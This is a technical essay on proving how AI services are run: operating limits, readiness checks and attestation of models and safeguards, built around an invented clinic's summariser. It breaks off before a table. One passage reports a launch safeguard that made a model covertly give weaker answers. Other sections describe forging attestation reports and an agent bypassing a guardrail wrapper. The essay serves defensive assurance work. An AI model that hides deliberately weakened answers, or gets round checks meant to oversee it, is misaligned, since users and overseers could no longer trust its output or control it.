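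The length of the time window affects how strict a coverage threshold is. With steady traffic, a provider could leave a filter off for 43 minutes and still reach 99.9% coverage over 30 days. Over a single day, the same threshold allows only 86 seconds. But a short window can make a percentage meaningless for a small customer. With 200 letters a day, one missed summary lowers the clinic's coverage to 99.5%, so a daily threshold of 99.9% would allow no misses.

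UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses a similar tool called a safety performance indicator, which combines a measured quantity with a threshold and ties both to a claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the indicator breaches its threshold, the claim is false, but the claim can also be false while the indicator stays within its threshold. For example, the clinic's filter could run on every summary and still catch far fewer errors than it did in testing. The standard also rejects a set of indicators that record only past incidents, because some must give warning before anyone is harmed.

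Ratiu and colleagues also propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If losses occur when no lower-level indicator has breached its threshold, the set of indicators is incomplete. At the clinic, one faulty summary wouldn't prove that the list of conditions is incomplete, because the safety case predicts about one every five working days. Several faulty summaries in one day, with every condition met, would suggest that it is.

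### Limits on what the system is used for

The error rate of 20 in 1,000 is weak evidence of how the system will perform on letters unlike those in the test. Engineers of automated cars face the same problem, and they call the conditions for which they designed a driving function its operational design domain. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, includes limits on surroundings, location and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. According to DGITM (2022), a document from the French transport ministry, the US Department of Transportation attempted a definition as early as 2016.

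The domain applies to a single function rather than to the whole machine. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to make this explicit in United Nations guidance by referring to a feature of the driving system instead of the whole system. Likewise, the hosted model behind the clinic's summariser may also run a shop's chatbot, and the two uses need separate limits. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, and that assessors should examine each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly approve particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving aircraft in general.

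Besides the subject matter, Khlaaf's proposed list of things to specify includes the people involved and characteristics such as age, language and race, because a system can work well for some groups and badly for others. For example, a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represented patients with darker skin is more likely to miss their cancers. At the clinic, children's doses often depend on body weight, so if the firm tested the tool only on adults' letters, the tool shouldn't summarise children's.

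Some domains are easy to express in numbers. In a railway example from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts set limits on image brightness and allowed the part in the picture to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. Software can check each image against such limits. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can write a domain in a configuration language, which helps keep it consistent through development and assessment.

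Conditions for letters are harder to check. Software can count pages and usually recognise the language, but there is no agreed way to measure whether something is "an ordinary discharge letter". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain, and that the limits stated for the whole system may not match those of the model's training data. For example, a two-page discharge letter in English could meet every stated limit and still list medicines in a table format that the firm never tested.

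The firm could train a second model to recognise unfamiliar letters. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) avoids such detectors because each would need its own testing and its own operational design domain. The clinic may still find one useful as an extra warning, but it would then depend on the detector's reliability too.

A domain can also exclude tasks that the system performs well. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours under hospital policy. Once the robot leaves its domain, every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses, however capable the robot is, and it should move to a safe state that its designers planned in advance. The clinic could exclude psychiatric letters for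 privacy reasons even if the summaries were excellent. The safe state would simply be for a clinician to read the original letter.

### Whether the parts still work

A suitable letter is no help if the patient's medicines list is two weeks out of date. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) covers this second kind of failure. It describes the legal department of an aerospace company, where staff without engineering training had built an AI agent that began to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working properly, and who would be alerted, nobody knew.

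Levy and Berger propose a readiness contract, the minimum set of observable conditions under which an agent counts as operational. Their example is an agent that extracts information from technical documents, and its contract has five conditions:

- The agent can reach its source documents and the index it searches.
- Typical searches return current and relevant material.
- The tools it calls run and return the expected fields.
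- Its output has the required structure and all mandatory fields.
- It has a valid owner and someone to whom problems go.

Software checks the contract on a schedule and after relevant changes, such as a model update or a change in permissions. More frequent checks find problems sooner but use more resources and raise more false alarms, so Levy and Berger recommend stricter contracts for agents that do more important work.

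They also built a prototype auditor and tested it on six invented situations. In four of them, including a missing source document and an agent without an owner, it reported that the agent was not ready. When it could not establish how fresh the source was, it recorded readiness as unknown, and when it could not inspect a private configuration, it did not report anything as verified. The distinction between "not ready" and "unknown" is useful for the clinic too, because an outdated medicines list needs a different repair from one whose age nobody can determine, even if clinicians should stop using the summaries in both cases.

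The evidence for the auditor is thin. Levy and Berger wrote both the situations and the expected answers, and they have not measured how many real failures the auditor would miss. The auditor also runs on a language model, so it can undergo the same unnoticed changes as the agents it checks. But the contract doesn't require a language model, and conventional software could check most of the five conditions.

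### Three changes outside the model

Like Anthropic's Claude Code team, the clinic's software firm sends requests to a model with its own settings and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions included with every request. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints of spring 2026 to three changes in this layer around the model.

| Change | Period | Known effect | Condition that could have exposed it |
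|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Slightly lower results in Anthropic's own tests | Each request asks for high effort |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Forgetfulness and repetition; no figure given | Each request contains all the reasoning so far |
| New instructions limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | A 3% drop on one evaluation | The system prompt's hash equals the reference value |

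Two of the changes overlapped for 12 days, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. The changes also affected different users, which helps explain why Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. It announced the change inside the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Such a notice requires every user to read it and judge whether the change matters. If the firm's software had checked that effort was set to high, it would have flagged the change on the first day.

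The bug was harder to guard against. To save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. A hash of the program would have changed, but that happens with every update, so the new hash would have looked routine. A condition on what each request contained would have been more informative. Some users also reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which was probably an indirect sign of the bug. Anthropic believes this happened because the bug prevented the system from reusing input it had already processed.

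The third change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. It found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. A published hash would have shown users on 16 April that the prompt had changed, though not whether the change did harm. That would have satisfied a commenter quoted by InfoQ, who wanted at least to be told of such changes. InfoQ also quotes a user who reported that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. A published hash could have helped to settle that dispute.

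### Which model answered

A product can also change models between one request and the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, describes classifiers that look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time) answers instead, and the app tells the user. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners without some of these safeguards. A hash of the weights would be identical for both, so a report that states a condition about the model also has to state one about its safeguards.

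Software that calls the model through Anthropic's API gets no substitute by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the caller receives a refusal, usually with a category such as "bio". The refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, and may contain no text, so if the clinic's software checked only for errors, it might file an empty summary. Legitimate work in the life sciences can trigger the biology classifier, so a letter about a dangerous infection might conceivably do so. Refusals can also be misread in tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, warns users of its testing software that a refusal typically scores zero, which looks exactly like a failure at the task.

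A developer can opt in to automatic fallback, in which case the response names the model that produced it. After a fallback, however, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those responses lack the marker for a switch because no model refused the request, so software that only counts markers will miss them. The software must also read the response's model field and the list of attempts. If the classifier fires partway through a streamed answer, the substitute continues from the text already written, so two models have written the answer but the opening message names only the first.

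*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, at launch, a safeguard made the model give deliberately weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism it apologised, and by 11 June the updated system card described a visible fallback instead. Under the original safeguard, a report that Fable 5 had answered would have been true even when the answer was weakened. To cover such cases, a condition has to rule out undisclosed limits on the answer as well as undisclosed changes of model.

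For the clinic, the condition is that only the model the firm tested, or a substitute it has also tested, writes any part of a summary. Anthropic's API lets a developer name up to three substitutes or accept the one Anthropic recommends. That recommendation can change, so a developer who accepts it might end up with a summary written by an untested model. The response fields are still only the provider's own statement about what it ran.

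### The clinic's list

The table gives the invented clinic's full list. Numerical precision is the number of bits the host uses to store each of the model's weights; using fewer saves money but can alter the answers. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of words is.

| Condition | Threshold | Time window and scope | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Tested model A or tested substitute B | Every part of every summary | Host |
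| Numerical precision | 16 bits, as in the tests | Every server that handles the firm's requests, at all times | Host |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, reasoning effort high | Every request | Firm and host |
| System prompt | Hash equals the reference value | Every request | Firm and host |
| Dose filter | Version 3 ran on at least 99% of summaries | Each day, including second attempts | Firm |
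| Age of retrieved data | Medicines list no more than 24 hours old | At the moment of each request | Firm |
| Logging | A complete record for every summary within one minute | Each day, all summaries | Firm |
| Tested document types | Typed discharge or outpatient letters in English, adults only, up to six pages | Every letter, before the model reads it | Clinic and firm |
| Clinician review | A clinician compares every summary with its letter | Before filing | Clinic |
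| Filter miss rate | At most 10% of deliberately planted errors | Last 30 days, at least 500 planted errors | Firm |

No single party can observe all ten conditions. The host knows the precision but not whether a clinician read the summary, and the clinic cannot see the precision. A report on an AI system may also have to include what people do, as the review condition does here, because the safety case relies on clinicians to halve the remaining errors. The bottom three rows are much harder to measure than the top four. A log can show that a clinician clicked "approve", but not that the clinician read the letter.

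Logging is on the list, although it doesn't prevent errors itself, because the other rows rely on records. Without it, a day with no recorded failures could be a day when nothing was recorded. The clinic left out the location of the host's servers. The location may matter for privacy law, but moving the servers wouldn't make any of the three claims about medicine errors less certain. The same test helps keep any list short, since a condition that could fail without weakening any of the claims belongs in another document.

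A list like this also needs a rule for deliberate changes. Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas builders of AI applications often depend on models that another company can update without notice. If the host replaces model A with a better one, the first condition no longer holds, even though the summaries may improve. The firm must then repeat its tests on the new model, recalculate the error rate, and check whether 99% filter coverage is still enough. If the new model makes errors in 10 of every 1,000 letters and the filter still stops 90% of them, the clinic could stay within its limit with coverage of about 87%. If the model makes errors in 30 of every 1,000, even full coverage would leave 1.5 faulty summaries per 1,000, and the clinic would need a better filter or more careful review before using the tool again.

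## Proving which hardware, software and model served a request

Only the host can see two of the conditions on the clinic's list, the model version and the numerical precision. With remote attestation, the server's hardware signs a statement of what the machine has loaded, so the software firm that built the summariser doesn't have to rely on the host's word alone.

### How a server proves what it has loaded

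No program can usefully measure itself, because a tampered one could report the hash of the genuine one. Each component therefore measures the next before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a machine with three layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, which can then hash an application. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.

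The hardware typically keeps these hashes in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. To add a measurement *h*, it calculates

new value = hash(old value followed by *h*).

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so a program that starts late cannot erase the trace of one that started earlier. The check itself has five steps:

1. The firm's software picks an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
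2. The hardware signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that ordinary software on the machine cannot read.
3. The checker follows the certificate chain. The chip maker's published certificate vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the key in this particular chip.
4. The checker confirms that the nonce is the one the firm sent, which rules out an old report.
5. It compares the register values with the reference values. It also confirms that the chip's firmware is current and that debug mode, in which the operator can read protected memory, is off.

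Birkholz and colleagues give names to the parties, and most later documents on attestation use them.

| Role | Task | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The host's server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes to expect | The host, or an auditor who has examined the software |
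| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a result | A checking service, or the firm's own software |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The firm |

The check can be circular when one organisation fills several roles. If the host supplies both the server and the reference values, and nobody else has examined the files behind those values, a match shows only that the host is running what it declared. The firm could avoid this by requesting attestation while it tests the model and keeping the hashes, which would then identify the exact system that made 20 errors per 1,000 letters.

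The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to the customer, who forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the server sends the evidence to the verifier in advance and shows the signed result to each customer. Customers then need to recognise only the verifier's signature, and the server can reuse the result, though it becomes less current over time. In both models, the customer does not trust the server until a valid result arrives, so an unreachable verifier can have the same effect as a failed check.

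### Graphics processors and model weights

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware, so a report on the main processor alone would omit the hardware that computes the answer. NVIDIA builds a secret signing key into its recent GPUs during manufacture. Its verification service checks the GPU's signed report, along with measurements from the main processor, against a list of known-good values. Prem, which runs an attested AI service, says in its documentation that customers receive a signed token for each GPU, containing the chip's identity, fingerprints of its firmware, and confirmation that its protected mode is on. They also receive an overall token containing their nonce.

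None of these items identifies the model. The hardware does not distinguish weights from other data, so a program has to hash the weight files as it loads them and add the result to the report. A loader could be written to hash model A's files and then run model B, so the model hash is useful evidence only if the measurements also include the loader's own hash and somebody has read the loader's code.

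The choice of files to hash also matters. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, allows the hash to cover a single weights file, several weights files joined in alphabetical order, or a manifest that lists a separate hash for each file. Only the manifest can include the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. A host could change either of those without changing the weights.

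Even a complete manifest describes only the stored files, and Tsyrulnikov warns that the model in memory can differ from them. For example, a host can keep 16-bit weights on disk and compress them to 8 bits while loading, without changing the model hash. To confirm the clinic's 16-bit condition, the firm also needs a measurement of the serving software and of the file that sets the precision.

Attestation can also prevent an unapproved machine from running a model. The developer encrypts the weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a server whose report matches approved values. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes one such scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, from the company OPAQUE. It is meant to protect developers from theft, but users could also benefit. If the developer of model A approved only serving software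 that keeps full precision, a host running software that compresses the model would not get the key. The scheme is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, but its 91 public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic check.

### Why a check at start-up goes out of date

According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. Suppose the host starts a server at 06:00 with model A, and the registers record this. At 14:00 an engineer loads model B into the running program, which doesn't add the new hash to any register. If the firm asks for a report at 15:00, it gets one with its own nonce and a valid signature, but with the measurements from 06:00, which identify model A.

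The nonce proves only that the hardware signed the report after the firm sent the nonce. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in the report may be much older, and that the machine's state can change immediately after signing. A timestamp has the same weakness, and it can also be less trustworthy because many TEEs have no clock of their own and must rely on one outside the protected area.

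Unlike more frequent reports, a record of every model loaded would have caught the switch to model B. The serving program could keep this record in a register. Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine from the server's owner, has registers that running software can extend in this way. Alternatively, the developers could write the program so that it loads one model at start-up and cannot load another without a restart. The firm would then rely on the program's code to keep the condition true between checks, and the hash would show that this code was running. Settings that a server fetches while it runs, such as a default reasoning effort, also need to be either recorded or fixed at start-up.

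### A receipt for each answer

Start-up evidence doesn't show which server handled a particular request. A host may run hundreds of servers, and Anthropic's misrouted requests in August 2025 went to real Anthropic servers with the wrong configuration. A receipt addresses this by linking one request and its answer to a model and a machine.

In Tsyrulnikov's design, the serving program creates a signing key when it starts inside the TEE and places the public half in the data that the hardware signs. The attestation report then covers that key, and the program uses the key to sign a receipt for each answer, so the hardware doesn't have to sign every answer. Each receipt is typically less than a kilobyte long. Tsyrulnikov forbids any other use of the key, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as a receipt.

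Everything in the receipt carries the same signature, but the recipient can confirm only some of it.

| Content of the receipt | How the firm can check it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and the response | Recalculate them from its own copies |
| Hash of the model files | Compare it with the reference value |
| Nonce (optional) | Compare it with the one the firm sent |
| Hash of the attestation report, and the platform's measurements | Obtain the report, verify it and compare the values |
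| Time, model name, version, sequence number, running time, memory use, security mode | It cannot; these are the program's own statements |

The security mode is either "production" or "evaluation". A customer that needs a production service should reject a receipt marked "evaluation" but should not treat "production" as proof, because a program could write that falsely. An earlier IETF format had a field for devices to report their own security level, and the working group removed it for this reason.

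Suppose the firm sends a letter with the nonce 5f90 (real ones are longer) and gets back a summary and a receipt. The firm's software checks the receipt's signature before reading the contents. It then checks that the hashes of its own copies of the letter and summary match those in the receipt, that the model hash matches the one from its tests, and that the nonce is 5f90. Finally, it verifies the hardware's report and checks that the report contains the key that signed the receipt. If any step fails, the firm can hold back the summary and leave the clinician to read the original letter.

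A receipt can pass all these checks and still be misleading. It shows that the program placed the two hashes in the same document, but not that the model produced the summary from the letter. To believe the model did, the firm has to trust the program, which again requires someone to have reviewed its code. This version of the draft also covers only the main processor. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode, so the firm would need separate evidence from the GPU.

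The request hash covers sampling settings and the system prompt only if they are part of the request, and even then it shows what the firm asked for, not what the server applied. A future version might add fields for the temperature and other settings, but these too would be values the program reports itself. Rerunning the request would not generally confirm them, because production GPU systems don't give exactly the same results every time.

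Later audits are harder. A nonce proves freshness only to the party that sent it, so an inspector who arrives in March cannot use the firm's nonces from January. The inspector also cannot be sure they have seen every receipt. Gaps in the sequence numbers may indicate missing receipts, but the numbering restarts whenever the program does, and a compromised program can write any number. An outside log with its own timestamps would help, as long as something forces the host to submit every receipt.

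The format may still change because Tsyrulnikov's document is an individual draft, which expires in January 2027. Tsyrulnikov has also filed a patent disclosure for it, which the IETF has published. A competing draft, the IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), places a key inside the receipt. The checker can use this key to confirm that nobody altered the receipt, but must get the signer's key by another route because an impostor could also enclose a key.

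### Tying an answer to a test result

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that works much like the two-stage check Reuel and colleagues discuss, but adds the model's test result to the evidence. The prototype's method is meant for audits where the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test questions.

Each side checks the TEE's attestation, then sends its material encrypted so that only the TEE can open it. The TEE runs the auditor's test on the model in a sandbox and produces a single score. It signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, test code and test data, and this statement goes into a public log. When a user later opens a session, a TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. Every answer then comes with an attestation that links the model, question, answer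 and score.

Keeping the questions secret helps the audit as well as the auditor, because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. The clinic's software firm could use the same arrangement with its own test letters, without revealing the patients' details to the host or seeing the model's weights.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the cost with that of running the same model outside the enclave.

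| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that inference in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. The first figure matches the table (5.80 / 2.61), but the second is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's (2.61 / 0.12). At the same prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

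Most of this cost comes from running a language model without a GPU. The isolation itself reduced speed by about 10%, and the hourly price doubled because the enclave needed a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version running on GPUs that have a protected mode could reduce the overhead to about five times.

NVIDIA's figures from 2026 are far lower. Its engineers ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on the same GPUs with protected mode on and off. Protected mode reduced tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5% with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. If a similar loss applied to the GPU in the table, 100,000 tokens would cost 13 cents instead of 12.

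The two results differ mainly because NVIDIA measured the overhead of protection on a GPU that supports it, while Schnabl and colleagues measured the overhead of doing without the GPU. NVIDIA's test also covered only steady operation, without the start-up check, a receipt for each answer or an audit. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and its results came from software that engineers had tuned for protected mode. Still, a designer who plans to use recent GPUs should start from an estimate of a few per cent and then measure how much overhead the receipts add.

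The prototype also shows why the audited model and the served model should be identical. The method allows a developer to audit a compressed model and serve the full one, with proof that the compressed model was made from the full one. But one version's score is only a rough guide to the other's. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on the GPU scored 58.9%. The GPU run also allowed longer inputs, which may explain part of the gap.

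### What the services on sale can prove

Companies already sell attested AI services, mainly to customers who worry about who can read their data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere added attestation to its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. The service runs on Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs.

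Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a small proxy program that customers run to check the service before sending it any data. On AMD machines, the proxy examines the evidence itself, following the background-check model. On Intel machines, it accepts a signed result from Intel's verification service, following the passport model. In both cases, the proxy confirms that the hardware is genuine, the software matches approved values, and the encryption key it will use belongs to the attested machine.

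This is good evidence of privacy. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* also lists the substitution of tampered code among the threats that attestation detects. The check proves the model's identity only if the approved values cover the weights, and it proves a safety condition only if they cover a safeguard. A customer cannot tell from a hash what the values cover. Cohere plans to publish all of its serving software, which would let outsiders see what the approved values represent. A Cohere director told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner could not establish whether verification happens on each request or only at start-up.

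NEAR AI gives its customers a token from Intel's verification service, which confirms that the workload runs inside a genuine, unmodified Intel TDX environment. NEAR AI concludes that the operator cannot read the data, but the customer also has to know which program is running, because a genuine environment can run a program that sends the data elsewhere. The GPU tokens that Prem describes support privacy in a similar way, but they don't identify the model or show that a filter was on.

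Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is also designed for privacy. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to it because outsiders can inspect its exact software environment. Such inspection can also reveal which models or safeguards the software is built to load, if the published files include them.

The difference matters to the clinic because a host could replace model A with a cheaper model without anyone reading the letters. Every privacy guarantee would still hold, but the clinic's first condition would not be met. Before relying on such a service, the firm should ask whether the approved measurements include the weights, the precision setting and the safeguards, and whether the service provides evidence with each request.

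### What the customer still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in other companies. In Cohere's *Security Model*, these are the makers of the processor and the GPU, and Intel, which runs the verification service. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both rents out the machine and vouches for it. The researchers suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers so that each party can choose which maker to trust. But every machine used holds a copy of the weights and the test questions, so a flaw in any one machine could expose both.

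Reference values cause a different problem when outsiders cannot reproduce them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes this problem at large cloud companies. Google publishes the firmware file for its protected virtual machines and signs its measurements, but it doesn't publish the source code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the file and check that the hash matches. Microsoft has released the source code of a layer beneath its customers' virtual machines, but customers cannot confirm that the running program was built from that code. A matching hash therefore shows only that the server runs the software the cloud company intended, and customers have to trust the company about what that software does.

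Weights are even harder to audit, because an auditor can't tell how the model will behave by inspecting the complete file. Matching weights to a reference value is therefore informative about behavior only if the model has been tested with those weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the party that controls reference values separately from the software provider and the application developer, which is a sensible precaution against a host approving its own changes.

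### Forged reports

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack made public in October 2025. They extracted secret attestation keys from Intel machines with up-to-date, fully trusted status. With such a key they could sign reports for machines that had no protection, and they passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running workloads unprotected. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD hardware. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the attacker needs physical access to the server. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type, and AMD takes the same view. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with an update.

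A stolen key is hard to detect because the signatures it produces are valid. OPAQUE acknowledges the same limit in its key-release scheme, where the key service cannot tell an authorised key from one an attacker has extracted.

Two later attacks also produced false reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. It let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports without touching the hardware, and it succeeded every time. The researchers also switched a protected machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which let the host read its memory. AMD issued firmware updates, which is one reason for a checker to require current firmware.

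*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a machine running any software an attacker chose could pass Intel's attestation as an approved machine. The parts for the attack cost $159, and the attacker needs brief physical access once. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that a simple software patch cannot fix the weakness, and that Intel and AMD again consider the attack outside the threats they design for.

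A customer can also verify a genuine report and still send data to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes how researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to the connection that carries it. None prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's evidence while the customer encrypted data for a compromised one. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

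Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models because they assume a trustworthy company guards the building. This assumption is reasonable for a customer who fears a hacker or a rogue administrator working remotely. It is less reassuring for a customer who wants proof that doesn't depend on trusting the host, because the host has physical access to the servers.

An attestation usually doesn't show where the machine is, either. The engineer at Ritual could run Google's published firmware on a machine at home and get a report that appeared to come from a Google data centre. Intel has proposed that operators sign a statement for each processor they control, though the tools had not shipped when the engineer wrote. A project called Proof of Cloud uses human witnesses to confirm who holds particular machines. Both approaches would help protect customers from someone impersonating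 a cloud company they trust, but not from a dishonest cloud company.

For most operating conditions, though, a mistake is a more likely cause of failure than forgery. If an engineer loads the wrong model or sends requests to a misconfigured server without forging anything, the new hash won't match the reference value, as long as the measurements cover the file that changed. Both of Anthropic's episodes were ordinary mistakes or product decisions. The clinic's firm can therefore benefit considerably from attestation, even if it would not rely on it to catch determined fraud by the host.

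### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer would not have to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it expresses the model's calculation as a very long set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights, the customer's question and the answer it sent satisfy them. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. Even a host that has extracted every key from its processors cannot produce a valid proof for a different model unless it breaks the cryptography.

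Such a proof would show the clinic that the model calculated this summary from this letter, which an attested receipt does not show. The equations also fix the arithmetic, so the host could not secretly compress the model. But the proof would not show that the summary was right, and it would show that the model was the one the firm had tested only if the firm had recorded the commitment during its tests.

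The obstacle to using proofs of inference is how long they take. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than the team's own enclaves, which were already about a hundred times slower than a GPU. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as normal service, a figure invented for illustration, a five-second summary would take about 83 minutes to prove, and one machine would need more than 11 days to prove the clinic's 200 summaries from a single day. Protected mode on a GPU slows service by only a few per cent.

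Spot checks would reduce the load. The host could sign all its answers when it sends them, and the firm could later choose 20 at random and demand proofs. If the host had used a different model for 10% of the summaries, the chance that at least one of the 20 came from it would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The 20 proofs would take about 28 hours at the same invented speed. The host would also have to produce its original answers using exactly repeatable arithmetic, which GPU services generally don't do today. The result would arrive a day after clinicians had filed the summaries, too late to warn anyone, though it could still support an audit or a penalty.

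## Showing that a safeguard ran, on one request and on all of them

The clinic in the invented example wants its software firm to run version 3 of the dose filter on at least 99% of the letter summaries. Only the firm can observe whether it does. Attestation of the model doesn't help, because the filter is a separate program and the firm could skip it without changing the model. For each summary, the clinic needs evidence that the filter ran. It also needs to know whether any summaries lack that evidence.

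### A public filter around a private agent

Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail to show that a safeguard ran on a single answer from an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans steps and uses tools such as web search. Strangers increasingly offer such agents as online services, and a developer may skip or misconfigure the advertised safeguard without users noticing. Outsiders could check by inspecting the whole agent, but developers often treat its instructions as a trade secret.

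Proof-of-Guardrail therefore keeps the agent private and makes only the safeguard public. A public program, the wrapper, contains the safeguard and its settings and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. It works in five steps:

1. The developer starts the wrapper inside a TEE, and the hardware records the wrapper's hash.
2. The developer loads the agent into the wrapper as secret data, which the hash does not cover.
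3. A user sends a question. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the safeguard, and calculates a second hash from the question and the answer together.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing both hashes, and the user receives it with the answer.
5. The user's software checks the signature and both hashes, using the published code and its own copy of the exchange.

Anyone can read the wrapper's code and confirm that it requests a signature only for answers the safeguard has handled. The method also allows a second hash, of the answer alone, but a proof based on that hash is weaker because a developer could attach an approved answer to a different question. At the clinic, a summary that matched one patient's letter could then appear under another patient's name with a valid proof.

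Jin and colleagues built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. They ran the wrapper on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and offered the agent as a bot on the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask for a proof in the chat. They then tampered with the system, changing a line of the safeguard's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the answer in another 100. The user's check detected the tampering every time.

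These trials confirm that the researchers implemented standard cryptography correctly. A harder attack would start from the agent, which the developer loads after the hardware has measured the wrapper. If the agent can run its own commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the safeguard while the wrapper's hash stays correct. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only agents made of prompts, with no executable code.

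### Seconds and dollars

The table gives the average times in their experiments. The content filter is Llama Guard 3, and the fact checker is Loki, which picks out the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence.

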